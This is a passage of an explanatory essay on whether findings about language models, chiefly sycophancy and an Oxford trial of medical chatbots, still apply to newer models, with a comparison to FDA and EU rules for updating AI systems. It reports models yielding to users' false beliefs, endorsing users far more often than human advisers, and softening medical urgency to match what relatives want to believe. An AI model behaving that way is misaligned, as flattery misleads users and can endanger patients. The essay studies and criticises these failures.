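The direction of an effect can carry over to new models if the claim includes whatever determines that direction. The claim that preference optimisation increases capitulation is wrong for Tülu 3. If the claim is limited to cases where the preferred answers come from a much more sycophantic model than the rejected ones, it correctly predicts the direction for both Tülu 3 and OLMo 3, including the versions that Blank and colleagues trained on reversed labels. A developer with a new base model could use this narrower claim when choosing which models should write the comparison data.

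Evidence also suggests that much larger models share one pattern with the small open models. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) gave false claims from different sources to four commercial models (two versions of GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5). The models followed reliable sources more often than unreliable ones, much as the small base models did. When a user and a reliable source backed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer switched to the source's answer more often than to the user's.

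The commercial models also followed the user's false belief about equally often whether they were told that the user would see the answer or that only a private grader would. The researchers conclude that factual sycophancy is partly a fault in a useful ability, revising answers in response to new information. This fits the base models' deference to claims in the question, since a model learning to predict text has to learn to use the text so far as evidence. It doesn't prove that pretraining is the cause in the commercial models, because outsiders can't test their base versions.

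The amount of sycophancy does not carry over from one model to another. In the same study, Sonnet 5 adopted the user's suggestion 78% of the time and Opus 5 only 21%, although the same company made both. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found a similar spread when they changed the prompt rather than the training. Adding a short profile of the user before the question increased inappropriate agreement in all 14 models they tested, by between 0.3 and 21.4 points. Researchers can use a claim about training to predict the direction in which a new model's behaviour will shift, but they need to test that model to learn the size of the shift.

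Specific weak points carry over even less well. Huang and Cai identified the 20% of questions on which the 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3 yielded most, then tried to find them by testing related models. A list made from its own preference-stage checkpoint was 90% correct. A list made from a sibling model was 50% correct, compared with 20% for a random list. An auditor could start with a sibling's list, but checking only those questions would miss half of the model's worst ones.

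To make a forecast from any of these claims, a researcher needs to know how the developer trained the new model, and companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google seldom publish enough detail. Outsiders usually can't find out which models wrote the comparison data, what instructions the AI raters received or whether the developer added a countermeasure. OpenAI's account of its April 2025 update to GPT-4o was a rare exception, since it mentioned a new reward based on users' ratings, but OpenAI published it only after the model had failed. Without such details, a procedure claim remains conditional: if the developer used this method and did nothing to offset it, the model is likely to be more sycophantic than it would otherwise have been.

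Developers can check the condition themselves, because they have the checkpoints from before and after each training stage and could run the same sycophancy test on both. They could also publish how the results changed at each stage without revealing their training data.

The size of the open models is another reason for caution. Blank and colleagues trained only models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, and found that larger teachers often capitulated more. Other results have been checked on larger models. Yao and colleagues repeated their single-question tests on models of up to 72 billion parameters and again found that post-training greatly increased the leads. Huang and Cai included models with 70 billion parameters, and Ibrahim and colleagues found their effect in both GPT-4o and the smallest model they trained.

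Reasoning may be a bigger gap. Yao and colleagues read the model's answer from a single token, and Huang and Cai tested reasoning models with the reasoning left blank. Many current assistants reason at length before they answer, and Feng and colleagues found that this reasoning can reduce sycophancy or disguise it. The first two studies can't show how far their results hold for such models.

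## Rules for medical software that changes after approval

Regulators of medical software also have to judge whether evidence about one version applies to the next. A manufacturer tests its software on one group of patients and submits the results, but may change the software before a hospital uses it. Requiring a new application for every improvement would discourage manufacturers from making them, but letting manufacturers change the software freely could leave patients depending on a version that nobody had tested properly. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) therefore lets manufacturers submit certain future changes for review in advance, along with the tests that each change must pass.

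The FDA normally evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same afterwards, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). The agency has authorised about 1,450 devices that use AI, most of them for radiology, cardiology and neurology. Most reached the market through the 510(k) route, in which the manufacturer shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. Novel devices of low or moderate risk can take the De Novo route, and the riskiest devices need premarket approval based on clinical evidence. Under any of these routes, the manufacturer generally has to make another submission before changing the device in a way that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness.

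### Locked and adaptive software

Locked software stays the same until the manufacturer releases an update, while adaptive software keeps changing as it processes new data. Suppose a hospital uses AI to look for tumours on lung scans. Without an update, a locked program would give the same result for the same scan in January and June. An adaptive program might adjust to the hospital's scanner during those months, so test results from January might not apply to the program in use in June. According to *AEGIS*, a 2026 paper on supervising medical AI after its release, devices on the market are generally locked.

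Locked software gradually becomes less accurate as patients, clinical practice and measurement change, according to *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation*, a paper on European device law. The regulator may not notice. *AEGIS* points out that the FDA's database of adverse events can't capture a gradual decline, because manufacturers don't have to report it. If the tumour program's detection rate falls from 90% to 85%, each extra missed tumour looks like an ordinary error.

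Manufacturers can retrain a locked program to keep up with such changes, but every retraining produces a new version. The FDA's advance review is meant for this situation.

### What a change plan contains

A predetermined change control plan, authorised with a medical device, sets out which changes the manufacturer may make later and how it must test each one. Congress gave these plans a legal basis in December 2022. The details below come from the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), which the agency reissued in August 2025. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025), a law firm's summary of the reissued version, describes the same three parts of a plan. The guidance is not binding, but manufacturers must follow a plan once the FDA has authorised it.

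The plan starts with a description of modifications, which lists the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make. The manufacturer might plan to retrain the model on more data of the same kind, support a new camera, or improve performance for a subgroup of the patients the device already serves. "Improve the model" would be too vague, because nobody could tell whether a given update was covered. The FDA recommends keeping the list short. The manufacturer also states how often it expects to update the device, whether software will make the changes automatically, and whether every hospital will get the same version. The FDA will consider automatic updates, but suggests that manufacturers limit how much these can change the device.

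Next comes the modification protocol, which sets out how the manufacturer will make and test each change:

| Component | What the manufacturer has to specify |
|---|---|
| Data | Where new data will come from, how experts will establish the correct diagnosis, and how the test data will stay hidden from the people developing the model |
| Retraining | Which parts of the model may change, and what triggers retraining, such as a certain amount of new data or a measured drift |
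| Performance tests | The measures, the statistical tests and the results the updated device must achieve |
| Update procedure | How users will receive the update and learn about it, how the manufacturer will monitor the device, and when it will restore an earlier version |

A manufacturer that can't resolve an update's test failures has to record them and not release the update. The FDA also expects manufacturers to compare each update with both the original device and the most recent version. Comparing it only with the most recent version could let small losses add up. Suppose a device detects 90% of cases and each update may lose up to 3 percentage points from the previous version. After five updates, the device could detect only 75%, even though every update had passed. A limit of 3 points relative to the original would keep detection at 87% or above.

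In the last part, the impact assessment, the manufacturer weighs the benefits and risks of each change, including the risk of bias against some patients, and then considers all the changes together. For example, two changes might each reduce sensitivity by an acceptable amount but together reduce it too much.

The FDA also says the labelling should tell users that the device uses machine learning and has an authorised plan, so its performance, inputs or use may change. After an update, the labelling should describe the change, the data behind it and the device's current performance. Devices that carry a unique identifier need a new one for each new version. Users of commercial language models often get far less information, sometimes only a tweet.

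A manufacturer usually needs a new submission to make a significant change that is not in the plan, or if a planned change can't follow the protocol. Most changes to the plan itself also need one. A plan can't allow changes to the device's intended use. Departing from the plan can make the device illegal to sell, and the FDA can respond by seizing devices or going to court.

Under the law, a company that wants to show its device is equivalent to a competitor's device with a change plan must compare it with the version the FDA reviewed, before any changes under the plan. The company can use an updated version for this comparison only after the FDA has cleared that version in a later submission.

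### A patient monitor with a new ability

One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is software for intensive care. It analyses signals such as heart rhythm and blood pressure and sounds an alarm when a patient is becoming unstable. The manufacturer plans to retrain the model on more data to reduce false alarms.

Fewer false alarms would be easy to achieve if the device could simply sound the alarm less often, but it would then miss more patients who need help. The plan therefore also sets a non-inferiority margin, the largest loss of sensitivity that the manufacturer may accept compared with the original device. Sensitivity is the share of genuine cases that the device detects. The FDA leaves the numbers blank, so suppose the margin is 3 percentage points:

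| Change in sensitivity (95% confidence interval) | False alarms | Can the manufacturer release the update under the plan? |
|---|---|---|
| −1 point (−2.5 to +0.5) | Significantly fewer | Yes |
| −1 point (−4 to +2) | Significantly fewer | No, because the test can't rule out a loss of more than 3 points |
| +1 point (−0.5 to +2.5) | No significant change | No, because the planned improvement did not happen |

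The first two updates have the same estimated loss, but only the first was tested precisely enough to pass. A manufacturer can't pass by running a small test and reporting that it found no significant decline.

In the FDA's second scenario, the manufacturer follows the protocol and retrains the model. Sensitivity and false alarms stay the same, but the model can now predict instability before it begins. The manufacturer wants to advertise this ability, which requires a new submission. The plan contained no method for testing predictions about a patient's future, so even good results on its tests can't support the new claim.

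In another of the FDA's examples, a manufacturer retrains software that recommends ventilator settings but has to use a different reference standard, the method for deciding what the correct answer is. The manufacturer then needs a new submission, even though its plan included retraining the model. Researchers who study sycophancy face a similar problem when they replace the AI model that grades replies.

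### How many devices have plans, and what happened after one update

Few manufacturers use these plans so far. *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) identified 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. Only 43 of them, or 5.4%, had a plan (Eglovitch, 2026, *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*). Dabek and colleagues call this a possible missed opportunity to improve devices, and conclude that manufacturers face as yet unidentified barriers.

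Predetermined change control plans may be becoming more common in radiology. *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices*, a 2026 preprint, found 34 radiology AI devices with such plans in data up to April 2026. The FDA cleared 22 of them in 2025.

Both studies also checked what the public can learn about the plans. Dabek and colleagues found all four elements they looked for (a list of changes, a protocol, an impact assessment and a way of notifying users) in 72% of cases. The radiology study scored public documentation from 0 to 8, and the average was 5. None of the public summaries described continuous monitoring of performance or stated how much drift would trigger retraining. For about a quarter of the radiology devices, the FDA's database did not match the device's own summary, and the researchers had to resolve the differences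 by hand.

These studies counted and described plans, but didn't measure how well devices work after an update. More direct evidence comes from a comparison of two versions of Fibresolve, software that helps doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. The first version used only CT scans. The second also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity, and falls back on the first version when these are missing. In *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues (2026), some of whom work for the manufacturer, ran both versions on the same 300 patients, 83 of whom had the disease. Specificity here is the share of the other 217 patients whom the software correctly classified as not having it.

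| | Version 1 | Version 2 | Difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 41.0% | 44.6% | +3.6 points (−1.2 to +9.1) |
| Specificity | 86.6% | 88.0% | +1.4 points (−0.5 to +3.7) |

The plan allowed a loss of up to 10 points on each measure, so the update passed easily. The results are weaker evidence that the update improved the software. The two versions disagreed about only ten patients, and the figures imply that the new version was right about eight of them. If the versions were equally good, a split at least that uneven would happen about 11% of the time.

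Because both versions were tested on the same patients, differences between patients can't explain the result. The comparison is good evidence that the update preserved the software's performance on those patients, but their records were collected between 2005 and 2018, so it is much weaker evidence of how well either version works on patients today. The margin was also generous, since a loss of 10 points would have meant missing about a quarter of the cases that the original version detected.

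### Criticisms and changes in 2026

The main criticism is that a plan covers only changes the manufacturer can foresee. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* argues that developers of innovative AI often can't anticipate their changes when they apply. A plan can cover a substantial technical change, as it did when Fibresolve's second version used a vision transformer, a type of neural network that relates every part of an image to every other part. But a manufacturer could hardly have planned in 2019 for a chatbot that discusses a patient's scan.

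The FDA probably could not remove this limit without giving up the advantage of reviewing changes in advance. The lack of public information about monitoring is easier to fix. The radiology study recommends that the FDA authorise plans only if manufacturers report their monitoring in a standard form. These reports would let outsiders check whether updates do what manufacturers expected.

Some companies wanted less regulation, but the FDA refused a petition to exempt computer-aided detection software from 510(k) review and reaffirmed change plans as its preferred way to manage updates, according to the radiology study. Interest in these plans is also growing abroad. RAPS's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs* reports that the International Medical Device Regulators Forum has finalised principles for regulators that want to adopt them.

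Generative AI, which produces text or images, is a harder case. As of June 2026, the Congressional Research Service found no sign that the FDA had authorised any device based on it. In August, the FDA (2026) asked in a discussion paper how it should assess such devices before release and monitor them afterwards. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) describes the proposed framework's two axes as how independently a device acts and how serious the consequences of a wrong output would be. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that the FDA has also made guidance on AI a priority for its 2027 financial year. The existing rules for change plans were written mostly for narrower software, so they are only a partial model for research on chatbots.

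### Two European provisions

The European Union's AI Act has a rule similar to the FDA's. Before selling a high-risk AI system, the provider must check that it meets the Act's requirements through a conformity assessment. Article 43(4) requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification". But if a system continues to learn after release, changes that the provider determined in advance and documented at the first assessment do not count as substantial modifications.

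The paper *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the law does not specify how much detail the provider must give about those changes. A provider could describe them so broadly that almost any update would qualify, and it is not yet clear how broad a description assessors would accept. The rule will matter in practice only when the Act's duties for high-risk systems begin. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reports that an amendment has postponed these duties to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices.

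An update can also trigger a new assessment under EU device law, and many manufacturers avoid the cost by leaving their AI models unchanged. A proposed reform of that law would introduce change plans like the FDA's.

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) takes a different approach. It is a voluntary code for companies that develop general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Its safety chapter deals with the most capable models and with large-scale risks, such as help with making biological weapons. A company can treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model, for one particular risk, if it meets three conditions:

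- The company foresees no materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm.
- The new model scores no higher than the reference model on relevant tests of dangerous capabilities, apart from a negligible margin.
- The company knows of no other difference between the models that would materially increase the risk.

The company can then skip some of the work it would otherwise have to do, including evaluation of that risk by independent outside experts.

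| | AI Act, Article 43(4) | Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| What the company compares | A change with a list it made in advance | A new model with an earlier one |
| When it has to think about the change | Before the first assessment | After it has developed the new model |
| What it can avoid | A new conformity assessment | Part of the assessment of one risk |
| Main weakness | It can't cover unforeseen changes | The tests may miss a difference that matters |

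The Code's approach is more useful to outside researchers, who rarely know what a developer has changed but can run the same test on both models. They can't fully meet the third condition, though, because they would need to know how the models were designed and trained, including whether a developer trained its model on the test.

### A change plan for a sycophancy finding

Researchers could borrow from both approaches by publishing a plan with each finding that states when readers may assume the finding still holds and when they need new evidence. Cheng and colleagues found that GPT-5 endorsed the user in about 91% of the advice replies that took a position, compared with 39% for human advisers. The plan below is an example for that finding, with invented thresholds.

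| Part of the plan | Illustration |
|---|---|
| Claim | When OpenAI's leading API model takes a position on a request for personal advice in English, it endorses the user at least 20 percentage points more often than the human advisers did. |
| Changes under which readers may presume it holds | Updates to the tested model that OpenAI describes as affecting only speed, cost or factual knowledge, for up to 90 days after the last successful test |
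| Changes that need new evidence first | A new model generation, a change from the API to the chat app, or the addition of memory or search |
| Retest | 500 of the original advice questions, with the same settings and grading instructions, and the old replies regraded by the same grader as the new ones |
| Margin | The claim holds if the 95% confidence interval is entirely above 59%, fails if it is entirely below 59%, and is otherwise undecided. |
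| Events that suspend the claim | OpenAI announces a change to the model's personality or its use of feedback, or users report a sudden change in how much it flatters them. |

The threshold of 59% is the human rate of 39% plus 20 points. For simplicity, the plan treats the human rate as exact. If the new model takes a position as often as GPT-5 did, in about 43% of its replies, 500 questions will give about 215 replies to count. The possible results then include:

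| Endorsement rate | 95% confidence interval | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 69% to 81% | The claim holds for the new model. |
| 62% | 56% to 68% | The result is undecided, and the team needs more questions. |
| 50% | 43% to 57% | The claim fails for the new model. |

A fall from 91% to 75% would be a real improvement, but the model would still endorse users much more often than people do, which is all the claim requires. Researchers who wanted to claim the rate was still about 91% would need a different margin. The team should also report endorsements as a share of all replies, in case the new model takes a position more or less often than GPT-5 did.

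Statistics alone can't determine the 20-point threshold. The team has to decide how large the gap must be to matter to users, and should publish its decision before the retest so that it can't choose a threshold that saves the claim after seeing a disappointing result. Holding every later model to the same threshold also prevents small losses from adding up.

If the claim fails, the team loses only the presumption that the finding applies to newer models. While the claim is suspended, the team can still report the last model for which it held and when that model was tested.

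### Where the comparison with medical devices fails

A medical device has a fixed intended use, which a change plan can't alter. ChatGPT's users ask it for recipes, code and advice about their marriages, and a change that makes it less sycophantic about one may not affect another. The illustrative plan therefore covers only advice in English through the API. This narrow scope makes the claim testable, but readers who care about the chat app, or about whether the model flatters their writing, will need other evidence.

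A bigger difference is that a device manufacturer controls the changes. It knows what it has changed, can test the update before release and can decide not to release it. An outside researcher can do none of this. If a new model fails the test, the researcher can withdraw or limit a claim, but can't withhold the model from users. Unlike an FDA plan, which regulates the device, the researcher's plan therefore regulates claims about models.

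Researchers may also get no notice that a model has changed, whereas a manufacturer in the FDA's system knows when it is about to depart from its plan. If a researcher's plan presumed that a finding held until OpenAI announced a relevant change, the plan would fail if OpenAI made the change silently or described it incompletely. This is why the illustration includes a 90-day limit. An expiry date can't detect a silent change, but it limits how long readers rely on an outdated result. It would work better with models whose providers promise fixed identifiers, since the weights at least should then stay the same.

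*Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring*, a paper that discusses the FDA's 2025 guidance, stresses that a plan does not permit unrestricted replacement of the model. A new generation of a commercial assistant, which may have a different base model and new training methods, looks much more like a replacement than a planned update. Researchers who followed the FDA's example would therefore assume very little about a new generation and use their plan mainly to decide how to test it.

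Manufacturers also have more incentive than researchers to publish a plan. A manufacturer with a plan can release updates without waiting for another review, yet only about one in twenty recent AI devices has one. A researcher who publishes a plan gets no comparable benefit, has to pay for retests, and may have to announce that a well-known finding no longer holds. Journals or funders could pay for the retests, but without that support most plans would probably lapse after the first expiry date.

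The comparison works much better for AI developers, because they control their models. A developer could publish the highest sycophancy rate it would accept for facts, advice and praise, test every update against both the original model and the latest one, and hold back any update that failed. Under such a plan, OpenAI would have had to measure sycophancy before releasing its April 2025 update to GPT-4o, and to agree in advance what to do if the result was bad.

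## The objection that a study tested an old model

Without a plan agreed in advance, disputes about whether a result still applies usually start after the study comes out. A critic, often the company whose model did badly, replies that the researchers tested an old model. Written out in full, the argument is:

1. The study tested model M.
2. Someone applies its claim to the models people use now.
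3. Those models differ from M in ways that bear on the result.
4. So the study does not support the claim.

A critic who objects that a study tested an old model needs to name a difference in newer models that would change the result, and give some evidence for it. People who raise the objection often shorten the third premise to "newer models are different", which is always true and proves little. A new model may answer faster and know about more recent events but still flatter its users as much as the old one did.

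The objection also doesn't show that the newer model behaves better. Suppose an assistant gave in to 30% of users' objections, and the developer then trained its successor on conversations about disagreement. The 30% is no longer a good estimate for the successor, but that doesn't mean the successor gives in less. Anyone who claims the problem is solved needs evidence about the new model.

### The Oxford trial

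A trial led by researchers at the University of Oxford drew this objection when it came out in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 people in the UK medical scenarios written by doctors, such as a student getting a sudden, severe headache on a night out. Participants had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose one of five courses of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The team randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group that could use whatever they normally would at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or their own knowledge.

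The researchers also gave each model the full scenario directly. On average, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of these tests, but participants using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases.

| How often a relevant condition came up | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model named one when given the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| The model mentioned one while talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
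| The participant named one at the end | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

The control group did better at this, with odds of naming a relevant condition 1.76 times as high as those of chatbot users. At choosing what to do, the groups did about equally well. (This is the trial that Reiter used as an example. Ranges such as 42 to 54% for GPT-4o's users are really average numbers of relevant conditions per answer, 0.42 to 0.54, and some people named more than one.)

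The table shows that participants often told the model too little and made poor use of what it told them. The researchers read 30 of the conversations and found that 16 opening messages gave only part of the necessary information. The person mentioned more symptoms later in just seven of those conversations. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. Of the conditions participants finally listed, 39% were correct, so they were hardly better at picking out the right suggestions than if they had picked at random.

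Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at The New York Times, pointed out that participants had used only three particular models, according to Axios' *AI is advancing too quickly for research to keep up*. By then OpenAI had upgraded ChatGPT to GPT-5.2. In a New York Times article reprinted as The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows*, an OpenAI spokesperson responded that current models were significantly better at health questions than the one in the trial, which OpenAI had phased out of ChatGPT, and were roughly six times as likely to ask a follow-up question.

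In Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots*, senior author Adam Mahdi defended the choice of models. They were state of the art when the team ran the trial in late 2024, and their medical knowledge was already so accurate that there was little to improve. "The problem was interaction with people," he said. In the paper, Bean and colleagues accept that newer models will probably score higher on medical tests, but say it is unclear whether users will benefit.

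### What studies test and what they claim

The first premise is easy to check for the Oxford trial, because the team named its models and gave the dates of data collection, 21 August to 14 October 2024. Few papers are this clear. In *Frontier Lag*, David Gringras and Misha Salahshoor audited 18,574 papers, published between January 2022 and April 2026, that tested language models in fields such as medicine, law and education. They used a language model to extract the details and checked a sample by hand. Of the papers whose full text they could analyse, only 18.4% gave the date of the tests. Among those that tested models with a reasoning mode, 21.2% reported whether it was on.

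For each paper, Gringras and Salahshoor used the Epoch Capabilities Index to compare the most capable model tested with the most capable one publicly available at the time of the test. The median gap was 10.45 points. For comparison, Claude Opus 4.5 scores about 8 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The best available model improved by about 12.5 points a year over the period, so the median gap equals roughly ten months of progress. The gap also grew by 4.07 points with each year of publication.

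This gap already exists on the day of the test, and slow publication then adds to it. But its size is uncertain because so many papers leave out the date. Gringras and Salahshoor assumed that undated tests took place 180 days before publication, and the result depends heavily on that assumption:

| Assumed delay between an undated test and publication | Median gap |
|---|---|
| None | 14.84 points |
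| 180 days | 10.45 points |
| 365 days | 3.83 points |

In the 746 papers that gave a date and tested a model with a known score, the median gap was 3.52 points, or between three and four months of progress. Researchers who report dates may be more careful to choose recent models, so the gap may be larger in other papers. The median paper was behind and the gap grew under every assumption, so both findings are much more certain than the size of the gap.

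The audit also supports the second premise. An estimated 52.5% of abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" or language models in general instead of the models tested, and the odds of this rose by 23% with each year of publication. Gringras and Salahshoor caution that findings from models behind the frontier can still be correct. They did not repeat any studies on newer models, so the audit can't show how many conclusions would change.

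Whether the second premise holds for the Oxford trial depends on which statement the critic is objecting to. The paper concludes that none of the three models tested was ready for direct patient care. But on their project page, Bean and colleagues write that "chatbots still make terrible doctors". In the University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice*, Rebecca Payne, the study's lead medical practitioner, says that "AI just isn't ready to take on the role of the physician". The objection is a fair response to these last two statements because they are about chatbots or AI in general.

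Other researchers can also widen a study's claim. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* describes the three models in the trial as "frontier" and uses the result to argue against letting AI assess patients' urgency with little or no clinician supervision. It came out in July 2026, when GPT-4o was more than two years old. By contrast, *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* tested GPT-5.5 and two other models on questions about breathing problems, and limits its findings to the prompts, settings, interfaces and period tested. Critics can't fault such a paper for its age, but readers who want to know about a later model need other evidence.

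### Whether the difference matters

Better medical knowledge could hardly have changed the main result of the Oxford trial. The models alone already scored 94.9%, so a perfect model would score only about 5 points higher. If the ratio between the participants' score and the models' score stayed the same, the participants' score would rise from 34.5% to about 36%. To show that the result no longer applies, a critic would have to show that newer models are better at communicating with people.

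This makes the follow-up questions the most relevant part of OpenAI's reply. But "six times as likely" could mean a rise from 2% to 12% of conversations or from 15% to 90%. And the questions help only if they bring out the symptoms that matter.

An experiment at Google shows that an assistant can diagnose much more accurately when it asks more questions. In *SymptomAI*, Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 13,917 Fitbit app users to five versions of an assistant built on Gemini. One version let users steer the conversation, to show how Gemini 2.0 Flash behaved without special instructions. The other four were told to collect more information before giving a diagnosis. Among participants who reported a diagnosis from a clinician, these four were about 28% more accurate on average than the first. If new instructions can improve a model this much, a newer model that asks more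 questions without being told to could plausibly do better than those in the Oxford trial.

However, Breda and colleagues counted an answer as correct if the right condition was among the five the assistant listed, and did not measure what users concluded from the list. In the Oxford trial, even when the model had mentioned a relevant condition, at most about half of the participants then named one. If a newer model mentioned one in every conversation and people made no better use of it, about half of them would still miss it. Follow-up questions mainly give the model more information about the person, so they do less to solve this problem.

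Several studies suggest that models are still weak in conversation. *MedRoundsQA* (2026) tested models in multi-turn medical consultations. The most common failure (40%) was staying vague after hearing enough to reach a diagnosis, and the next (30%) was not asking the few questions that would have settled the diagnosis. Stronger models failed less often, but the mix of failures was almost identical for GPT-4o, DeepSeek and Gemini.

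In *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (2026), every model did best at diagnosis and worst at weighing alternative explanations, whatever its family, size or generation. Both results are evidence that newer models have similar weaknesses to older ones, but neither shows that newer models are equally bad, so a critic could still be right that the 34.5% is out of date.

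*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) describes an evaluation of a newer product, ChatGPT Health. In more than half of clear emergencies, ChatGPT Health recommended being seen within a day or two instead of going straight to an emergency department. In borderline cases, its advice also tended to become less urgent if the prompt mentioned that family or friends had played down the symptoms. This is close to sycophancy, because the advice shifts toward what the people around the patient would like to believe.

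The test's format may explain part of this. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) repeated part of the evaluation on five other models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. Replacing exam-style questions with messages like those a patient would write changed the overall result by 6.4 percentage points. A better result on a newer model could therefore come from a change of format.

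### Repeats with newer models

Researchers would ideally check whether the Oxford result still holds by repeating the trial with new participants and a current model. Syfrah, a site that republishes trial registrations, lists a similar study, NCT07250516, which randomly assigns people without medical training to DeepSeek or a search engine. That study could show whether the result extends to another company's chatbot, but not whether ChatGPT has improved.

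Tests without human participants are much cheaper. *ChatGPT Is Still Not Good Enough at Giving Care-Seeking Advice* gave 16 ChatGPT models 45 short descriptions of patients, ten times each, and asked whether the person needed emergency care, non-emergency care or self-care. The best model, o1-mini, was right 78% of the time. The study found no overall improvement with newer models, though reasoning models such as o4-mini were better at recognising when people could look after themselves. Taking the least urgent of several answers from the same model raised accuracy by 4 points, which suggests the models tended to be too cautious.

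This is evidence against the assumption that each new model gives better medical advice, but it has limits. With only 45 cases, the margin of error on the best score is plus or minus about 12 points, although comparisons between models are more precise because they all answered the same cases. HealthCapital's *Too Cautious for the Healthcare System* reports that the researchers acknowledge few of the cases were real emergencies. OpenAI has since released the GPT-6 models, so a critic could now raise the same objection to this test. The test also measured the models' accuracy alone, which was not the main problem in the Oxford trial.

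AI-simulated patients are also a poor substitute for people. When Bean and colleagues replaced their participants with simulated ones, 61% named a relevant condition, but the simulated patients did well in different scenarios from the people. Exam questions were no better a guide. In several cases a model scored above 80% on questions about a topic, while fewer than 20% of participants gave the right answer. Higher test scores from a developer are therefore not enough to show that people would now do better.

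The objection succeeds against some claims based on the trial and fails against others:

| Claim | Does the objection succeed? |
|---|---|
| In autumn 2024, people using these three models did much worse than the models alone. | No, because the claim is about those models at that time. |
| A model can do very well on medical questions while its users do badly. | No, because one well-documented case is enough. |
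| People often leave out symptoms that matter. | Mostly no, because this is about people, although a model that asks good questions can make up for it. |
| People using today's chatbots identify a relevant condition about a third of the time. | Yes, because newer models may communicate differently. |
| People are better off with a search engine than with a chatbot. | Yes, because both chatbots and search engines have changed. |

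### Slow research and fast companies

The physician Vinay Prasad makes this objection in *A new paper compares Gemini with Open evidence with ChatGPT* (2026). He discusses a comparison of medical AI tools published in June 2026, at least four months after the last tests. He calls it "already obsolete" and argues that academic medicine is too slow to study these products. His example suits the argument because the paper's main result was a ranking. But he goes too far in calling such results useless by the time they appear, since a paper may also contain findings about users that a new release does not affect.

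The Oxford trial took almost 16 months to reach print after the last participant finished. The team needed nearly seven of those months to analyse the data and submit the paper, and the journal took another nine to review and publish it. Researchers can avoid most of the second delay by releasing a preprint, but in this case the models would still have been more than half a year old.

If people dismissed every study of a replaced model, companies would benefit from these delays. A developer that releases a new model each year could answer almost any trial with users by pointing out that the model has changed. The only evidence about its current product would then come from its own tests. Outside groups such as Gray Swan do test current models, so Julia Powles, a law professor at UCLA, overstated the problem when she told Axios that the only checks on AI development "are internal to the firms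 themselves". But a trial with hundreds of people takes longer to prepare than an automated test, and only the developer can start such a trial before the model is released.

Developers may also improve a model because of a study they dismiss as out of date. Mark Finlayson, a computer scientist at Florida International University, told Axios that AI research can have "a very short shelf life", and that companies spend their time producing models that address problems others have observed. If OpenAI trained ChatGPT to ask more questions because researchers had shown that people leave out symptoms, the new behaviour would be a sign that the research was useful.

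### Reassuring results expire too

The objection applies equally to favourable and unfavourable results, though critics mostly raise it against unfavourable ones. Gringras and Salahshoor tested whether papers with negative conclusions used models further behind the best available than papers with positive conclusions did, and found no significant difference. Someone who dismisses the Oxford participants' 34.5% because the models were old should be just as wary of the 94.9% that the same models scored on their own.

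The Google experiment had a reassuring result with the same problem. Clinicians judged that the assistant's lists of possible conditions contained the right one significantly more often than lists other clinicians had made from the same conversations. By September 2026, Google had moved from Gemini 2.0 Flash to version 3.8. The newer model is probably more capable, but an assistant built on it would need to be tested before anyone could assume it does equally well. The clinicians who made the comparison lists had also only read the conversations and could not ask their own questions, so the result did not show that the assistant was better than a visit to a doctor.

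Reassuring results from an old model may not hold for a newer one, even if models generally improve. Bean and colleagues describe their results as a "lower bound on performance". That may be reasonable for test scores, but a new model can be worse for users even when its test results look good, as happened with OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o.

The two kinds of mistake can also have very different consequences. Someone who relies on an outdated warning may miss useful advice, but someone who relies on an outdated reassurance may get the kind of dangerous advice that GPT-4o gave one participant in the Oxford trial, who described symptoms of bleeding around the brain and was told to rest in a dark room. Where errors can be this serious, a reassuring result should need renewal sooner than a warning.

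### Four hard cases

If a clinic's app still runs on GPT-4o in December 2026, a month before OpenAI withdraws the model's last snapshots, the objection fails because patients are still using the old model. The clinic should still test its own app, since its instructions may make the model ask more questions than it did in the trial. Llama 3 could stay in use much longer because its weights are open. Bean and colleagues chose it partly because developers were likely to build specialised medical models on it.

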